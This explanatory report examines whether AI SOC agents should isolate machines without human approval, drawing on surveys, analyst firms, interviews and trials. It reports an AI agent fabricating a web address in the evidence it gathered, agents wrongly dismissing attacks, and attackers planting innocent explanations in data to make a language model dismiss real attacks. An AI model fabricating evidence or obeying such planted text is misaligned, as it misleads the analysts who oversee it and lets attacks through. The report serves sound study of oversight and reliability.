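Leaders usually describe AI more favorably than the people who use it. The widest gap was in a 2025 survey by the security vendor Exabeam, in which 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts said AI had significantly improved productivity, according to Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*. In Swimlane's survey, three-quarters of leaders and about half of practitioners said AI was extensively deployed. Darktrace found that 18% of chief information security officers (CISOs) but 9% of threat analysts said AI could act independently in their SOC, while 5% of CISOs and 27% of threat analysts said it only made recommendations.

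Darktrace concludes that practitioners have the more realistic view. They see the tools every day, but the two groups may work for different employers, as Zorz notes they did in the Swimlane survey. Analysts may also have their own reasons for rating AI poorly, since Digitalisation World reports that 37% of the organizations in Exabeam's survey had cut staff because of automation.

The pattern also depends on the question. The research firm Omdia surveyed 500 security professionals for Rapid7, a security company, and found executives 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance. Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026) says that 97% report positive outcomes, but 81% of the sample were security chiefs or SOC managers, and 3%, or about 15 people, were threat hunters and incident responders. The 97% figure therefore mostly reflects the opinion of people who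 run SOCs.

In Abnormal's survey, analysts were slightly more likely than leaders to expect autonomous SOCs. That doesn't mean analysts liked the idea more, since people can expect a change they don't want.

### Why Gartner and Forrester reject the autonomous SOC

Gartner and Forrester sell research and advice to companies that buy technology. Gartner also licenses some reports to vendors, who give them to potential customers, so the reports that circulate most freely are often ones a vendor found useful.

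Gartner rejects the idea of a fully autonomous SOC in a report titled *There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*. According to Riedel Networks' *Predict 2025*, a page offering the report for download, the report's argument is that people will always contribute critical skills, so security leaders should use AI to augment staff rather than replace them all. Gartner analyst Pete Shoard argues in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that complete automation is impossible because it "would require flawless accuracy". Shoard adds that by the time a team has automated one problem, ten new ones will have arisen.

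Shoard also forecasts that by 2027, a quarter of common SOC tasks will become 50% more cost-efficient, 45% of SOCs will reconsider whether to build or buy AI detection, and 30% of SOC leaders will have failed to bring generative AI into production because of inaccuracies and hallucinations. By 2030, 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode. Shoard gives no method for these numbers, and it's hard to imagine what evidence would disprove the last one. The forecast about failed generative AI projects is the most relevant to trust, because it attributes the failures to the AI's mistakes. Prophet's finding that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them is consistent with that forecast, although Prophet sells ready-made AI tools as an alternative.

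Forrester's *The "Autonomous SOC" Is A Pipe Dream* argues that SOAR playbooks suit simple, repeatable work, but attacks vary constantly. Each step added to a playbook, such as isolating a computer, checking a file's reputation, deleting the file or blocking the sender, reduces the number of incidents it applies to. Forrester says practitioners struggle to get much value beyond five to ten playbooks, most of which only gather information. It also argues that security tools have to follow rules that human attackers break, unlike in chess, where a computer could beat Garry Kasparov because both sides accept the same rules.

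The point about playbooks is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write enough of them to run a SOC, but a much weaker reason to require approval for a playbook that does apply, since a narrow playbook is easier to test. Part of the argument also doesn't apply to AI SOC agents, because they choose their own steps. The contrast between inventive humans and rule-bound machines is more outdated. TechSpective describes a 2025 ransomware campaign in which an AI model autonomously carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft, so an attacker that improvises may also be software.

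### Whether containment needs flawless accuracy

Shoard's accuracy argument is about replacing all security operations staff. A case for having a person approve each containment action would also have to account for analysts' mistakes.

Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts about different laptops, 90 of them real attacks, and the software isolates every machine. At the $500 per wrong isolation assumed earlier, its 10 mistakes cost $5,000. Now suppose an analyst has to approve each isolation, and rejects 8 of the 10 false alerts but also 5 of the 90 real ones. The analyst makes only 7 mistakes, but if each attack left to run costs $20,000, those mistakes cost $101,000, not counting any damage done while the requests waited. If the machines were payment servers, at $200,000 for each wrong isolation, the software's mistakes would cost $2 million and the analyst's $500,000, so requiring approval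 would be well worth it.

The less accurate decision-maker can therefore be the better choice for laptops and the worse one for servers.

Shoard has a stronger case against a SOC with no people at all, though "flawless" is still too high a standard, because by the vendors' own figures staffed SOCs leave a large share of their alerts uninvestigated. The better objection is that somebody has to discover the mistakes. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) describes declaring a real threat harmless as the worst failure of an AI SOC agent. The owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will call the help desk, but nobody calls about an attack that the agent has dismissed as harmless. Removing people from triage may therefore be riskier than removing them from some kinds of containment, even though containment sounds more drastic.

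Gartner doesn't insist on human approval for every action either. In September 2025, it said organizations would need countermeasures that act "independently of humans" to neutralize attackers before they strike, and it called the eventual result an "Autonomous Cyber Immune System" (Gartner, 2025). This is in tension with "never autonomous", but both can hold if people still run the SOC and some defenses act without them.

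### Hype and market penetration

Gartner calls the claimed benefits of the AI SOC agents now on sale "mostly unproven" in an October 2025 research note that it licensed to Sangfor. It advises one-year subscriptions and warns against tying a purchase to staff cuts. Gartner based the note on hundreds of conversations with organizations considering or evaluating the agents, and on vendors' demonstrations and case studies. This evidence is enough to support "unproven", but it isn't a test of how often the agents are wrong.

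Gartner also places technologies on a "hype cycle", a curve of expectations over time. *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026) describes five phases. An Innovation Trigger draws attention to a technology, and hype exceeds proof at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Early users then report poor performance and low returns in the Trough of Disillusionment. Benefits start to show on the Slope of Enlightenment, and the technology goes mainstream on the Plateau of Productivity. Gartner says technologies often take three to five years to go through these phases, and some drop out.

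Analysts draw the curve using their own judgment, informed by surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients. It doesn't measure whether users trust a technology, and its shape makes eventual recovery look like the normal outcome.

In the June 2026 edition of Gartner's Hype Cycle, AI SOC agents moved from the Innovation Trigger to the Peak of Inflated Expectations, as SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) also reports. Dropzone, which Gartner lists as a sample vendor, puts the agents' market penetration at 1% to 5%.

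That seems to contradict Gartner's own 2025 survey. MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) reports that 42% of the cybersecurity leaders surveyed said their organizations were piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response, and another 46% planned to start within a year. If all of the second group had followed through, 88% would have at least a pilot by now.

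Some of the difference arises because a pilot isn't a purchase, but definitions probably account for more. Gartner counts only stand-alone systems that work across a SOC's tools. It says many products sold as "agents" are AI assistants, which are features inside a single product. It puts the penetration of assistants at 20% to 50%, a range that includes the 42%. Many leaders who reported using agents may have had an assistant in mind. The same confusion could explain why 67% of Darktrace's respondents say they have "agentic AI" in their security tools. None of these figures measures the share of SOCs that let an agent contain an attack, which must be smaller than the share that use one at all.

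Gartner doesn't seem to have softened its view since June 2026. In February, Gartner (2026) advised building human-in-the-loop procedures into AI-supported work. In September, Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), an article sponsored by Prophet, still opened with a Gartner forecast that 70% of SOCs will pilot AI agents and only 15% will see results, though the forecast may be older. Prophet, which sells such agents, used the forecast to introduce a guide to evaluating them. Forrester's position is harder to date. Its argument is about playbooks and machine learning rather than AI SOC agents, so it is unclear whether Forrester would argue the same against products on sale in late 2026.

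## What practitioners write, say in interviews and do at work

Survey respondents choose from prewritten answers. When SOC staff explain in their own words why they want to approve containment, they talk as much about their networks as about AI. They say that records are missing, old systems break easily, and customers will ask who was responsible. Some of their colleagues think waiting for approval is more dangerous. In a few studies that recorded people checking an AI's verdicts, the checks were weaker than the word "approval" implies.

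### Why practitioners want to be asked

*A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots* is a self-described rant by Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud and former Gartner analyst, about people who expect a SOC with no humans. His argument relies heavily on "tribal knowledge", meaning facts about a network that exist only in somebody's head. A large company may run everything from 1970s mainframes to modern cloud services. Vendors promise that their software will look up each machine in the asset inventory, but Chuvakin pictures an inventory "last updated in 2008". If nobody has recorded that an old server runs the warehouse, the software can't take that into account before isolating the server.

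Chuvakin was milder at Gartner's 2025 security summit, calling autonomous response to intrusions "plausible but risky," Cybersecurity Dive reported. Chuvakin had seen many models recommend actions that made no sense on the network in question, but still wanted machines to fix some problems in the far future. Upendra Mardikar, security chief of the financial company TIAA, told the summit that "we don't want complete autonomy" and that a human has to be in the loop. Jose Veitia, director of information security at Red Ventures, wanted businesses to validate every action.

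Tribal knowledge is a good reason to require human approval only if the approver has it. An analyst with ten years at the company may remember the warehouse server, but a contractor covering the night shift for several customers probably doesn't, and will look it up in the same stale inventory. The analyst could also list the machines that software must never isolate. That would protect them at any hour, but it wouldn't cover any machines the analyst didn't think of.

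The fear of disrupting the business is partly based on experience. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. If the model had been allowed to block traffic, it could have stopped the backups. The manager also worried that an AI might isolate a critical server or block a business partner's domain.

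A security chief in the same study asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake, and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. This person said customers hit by ransomware "want accountability". Approval makes a named person formally responsible for each action. But other participants thought analysts feel less personally accountable once they share a decision with an AI, so the person who approves an isolation may not feel responsible for it.

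### Why others don't want to wait

One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong verdict. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," the analyst said, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees said its SOC already used a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places in an implausibly short time. Security chiefs in the study considered automation essential because of the volume of alerts.

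The argument for isolating machines without waiting for approval is strongest for laptops, where a mistaken isolation does little harm. Waiting harms people who have no say in the approval, such as customers whose records the attacker copies in the meantime. The person who approves an isolation that breaks something will hear about it within hours, but nobody may ever trace a stolen database to a request that sat unread for half an hour. Analysts therefore have a reason to be more cautious about acting than their employer's interests justify.

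Attackers have also become faster. Microsoft warns that AI has cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*, Infosecurity Magazine). Amazon investigated attackers whose AI found a previously unknown flaw and took full control of a server in 11 minutes (Huergo, 2026, *Hackers utilizan una inteligencia artificial para descubrir una vulnerabilidad desconocida*). Under the break-even rule, a faster attack raises the loss from waiting and so lowers the confidence software needs before acting alone.

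Attacks are changing in more than speed. SANS's course page *SEC536* summarizes a paper on an attack against the AI company Hugging Face that ran for about four days without a human directing it. Such an attacker doesn't pause between phases or tire of failed attempts, although most response playbooks assume it will. Still, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, so a fully autonomous attacker doesn't necessarily finish before people can respond.

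Vendors say their customers already trust AI to act. In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), an executive at the vendor Exaforce says that trust came sooner than expected. Exaforce sponsored the article, and the claim also helps it sell its products.

### Whether good practice makes speed less important

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks that use AI. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability and "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

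That is a strong argument for spending on prevention before buying an AI SOC agent, but a weaker one for keeping human approval. Good practice reduces the number of attacks that get in, but it doesn't slow down the ones that do. More attacks will get into organizations that neglect the basics, and the NCSC itself warned that AI leaves them less margin for error.

The finding may also soon be out of date. Huergo's article appeared three days after the NCSC's announcement, and no customer could have patched a flaw that nobody knew about. The NCSC has since written in another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier AI models changes the risk calculus for all organizations.

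### Automatic containment in practice

Darktrace's *AI neutralizes IoT attack that threatened to disrupt the Tokyo Olympics* describes an attacker whose foothold on the victim's network was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card. The attacker used it to scan other machines and try to spread to them through Windows file sharing. Darktrace's automatic response product, Antigena, blocked those connections. The security team then quarantined the device completely until someone could find and unplug it.

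Darktrace chose this success story, as Microsoft chose QNET, but it shows one way to divide the work between software and people. The software took the narrow action at once, and people chose the quarantine, which Darktrace calls Antigena's most severe action. A SOC can therefore get much of the benefit of speed without letting software cut machines off entirely.

There are few well-documented cases in which automatic isolation stopped a business from working. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because vendors have no reason to publish them and victims have little reason to publicize that they took themselves offline.

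Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 200 employees, 343 devices and 26 types of attack. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 for the alternative, but it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32. About 2 of its 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, so roughly 88% were correct. That rate would be ample for the laptops in the earlier example but slightly too low for the payment server. The simulated company also keeps complete logs and an accurate list of its devices, which Chuvakin says real companies lack.

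### From false alarms to missed attacks

Before language models arrived, practitioners complained mostly about false alarms. For the 2022 study *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and traced many supposed false positives to legitimate activity. Thurner and colleagues cite it among several studies that found little use of AI in SOCs. Researchers attributed the low use to unreliable alarms and models that nobody could test properly.

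Thurner and colleagues spoke to 25 people at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, for an average of 79 minutes each. Seven were analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own organization to test it) and six managers or security chiefs. Participants proposed uses for language models, rated their impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then had to argue against it.

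The interviewees liked language models for writing reports and summarizing threat news. For triage, a majority preferred assistance to automation, and most wanted people to verify a model's output before it takes effect. In almost every interview, over-reliance got the highest ratings of the five risks the researchers asked about. One security chief described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

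Many participants suggested reducing missed attacks by making the model err on the side of false alarms and having people sort them out. That works for triage if people have time to do the sorting. It would work badly for automatic containment, because each false alarm would take a healthy machine offline. A SOC that wants both would need a low threshold for showing an alert to an analyst and a much higher one for acting on it automatically.

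All the participants had experience with language models and volunteered to discuss them, and most worked in Western Europe. Some interviews are nearly two years old, so complaints about hallucinations may concern models that SOCs have since replaced. The complaint that models lack information about the company's network will probably last longer, because switching to a better model doesn't update the asset inventory.

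A few participants admitted that they don't always check a model's output. The manager with the misidentified backups said that when a tool works well, people skip a review because it's easier, then skip it "again and again", until the human is out of the loop without anyone having decided on it.

### Closing tickets with an AI companion

Interviews can't show how often people skip the check, but work records can at least show which AI verdicts they accept. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months. They built an AI agent that investigates an alert, gathers evidence from the SOC's tools and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The agent could only read data, so it couldn't isolate anything. The other analysts could use it during the last four months.

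Banstola and colleagues studied six analysts who used a tool to draft reports on 108 tickets. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

| What the analyst kept | Share of 108 tickets |
|---|---|
| At least some of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommended action | 69% |

On 34 tickets, analysts removed the AI's recommended action and filed a report recommending none, though they usually kept most of its investigation. They never added an action that the AI hadn't suggested. Many of the disagreements stemmed from local knowledge. The AI marked 15 alerts as uncertain because a computer had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts approving the reports had what Chuvakin calls tribal knowledge. They knew that students set up such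 tunnels all the time, so they closed the alerts as benign.

In almost all the disagreements, analysts moved the verdict towards benign. They changed 26 uncertain verdicts to benign and rejected seven malicious ones outright, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the AI's benign verdicts. The AI may well have been right each time, since most alerts are harmless. But analysts would also have accepted them all if they had stopped looking once the AI labelled an alert benign, and nobody independently investigated the tickets to find out which explanation is correct.

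Analysts caught one fabrication by the AI, a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in the evidence, but only after one of them asked where it had come from. Analysts were reluctant to rely on the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Before that, they had used it on three tickets in four weeks. In the last four weeks of the recorded period, they used it on 48% of all tickets. The screenshots let them check a claim without repeating the lookup, which may be a better basis for trust than a confidence score.

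Half of the tickets took longer than 11.5 minutes to close, counting interruptions, while the attackers in Huergo's article took over a server in 11 minutes.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) planted wrong verdicts to test whether people catch an AI's errors. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. For the trial, Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being fast and accurate. A control group of 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasoning, and 59 got the emails in an order set by the agent without knowing that an agent was involved.

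The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and wrote plausible justifications for the reversed ones. Every queue included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that about 95% of the "harmless" ones were correct.

When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. The agent's verdicts also helped analysts clear harmless emails. Analysts who saw a verdict cleared 86% of these emails, compared with 65% for the control group.

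Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails that the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already works this way. But "mostly agree" hides a real choice. Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails, of which 50 are malicious. Applying the trial's percentages gives roughly these results:

| Who reviews the cleared emails | Attacks caught, of 50 | False alarms | Analyst time |
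|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 27 | 133 | 30 hours |
| Analysts who don't see it | 42 | 333 | 40 hours |

The hours are calculated by taking the trial's times as minutes per email. Bono's table labels them as seconds, but nobody can inspect an email and its attachments in two seconds.

Whether catching 27 attacks justifies 30 hours of review depends on how serious the attacks are. In such a review, analysts catch about 50% more attacks when the agent's verdict is hidden until they have formed a view, which supports the condition for informed approval in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. A SOC could also hide the verdicts on only a small random sample, which would take a fraction of the time and still show how often its agent is wrong.

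The agent's verdicts that something is malicious matter more for containment, because those are the ones analysts are normally asked to approve. Bono found no sign that analysts rubber-stamped these verdicts. Analysts who saw a false one accepted it 54% of the time, and the control group misjudged the same kind of email 48% of the time, a difference well within chance. But analysts who saw the verdicts also rejected 12% of the correct ones. If 80 of 100 such verdicts are correct, software acting alone makes 20 mistakes. With these reviewers, about 11 wrong actions go ahead and about 10 real attacks get through, so the total hardly changes. Approval would replace some needless disruptions with missed attacks, so its value again depends on the agent's accuracy.

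Judging emails differs from deciding whether to isolate a computer, and an analyst who knows the network might do better. The trial also planted far more attacks than most analysts see in a day, and reviewers who rarely find anything may well be less careful.

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI's verdict was "safe". This is probably Bono's result, since 46% is 2.7 times 17%, so it shouldn't count as a second experiment. Antipov would let AI investigate by itself within set limits but would put tighter limits on its power to block systems.

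### When another machine does the checking

A second review by AI may not make up for human reviewers' mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common designs for AI agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents had to search the logs and either dismiss each alert or pass it to an analyst. They missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

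A common failure was to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches found no surrounding activity. An empty result might only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place or, as Antipov points out, that the log never arrived.

Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. One design that reread and revised its own decisions corrected 16 errors but made 79 correct decisions wrong. Another, which generated questions to check its decisions, corrected 25 errors but made 132 correct decisions wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge corrected 31 decisions and made no correct ones wrong. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts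 and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The 3.1% is less impressive than it looks, because two web server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules, missing only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raising no false alarms. The test therefore provides little evidence about subtle attacks, and only two of its alerts involved an attacker gaining higher privileges. The five common designs look worse in this light, because they missed so many alerts that a simple rule would have caught.

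Canale's simulation suggests a less resource-intensive safeguard, which is to limit in advance what the AI may dismiss. Without such limits, a language model dismissed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also 31% to 44% of the attacks, and attackers could make it dismiss more attacks by planting innocent explanations in data they controlled. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model dismiss others only when it was highly confident. Under those rules, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated companies, but it dismissed four attacks when tested on three new simulated companies.

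The rules can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning it.
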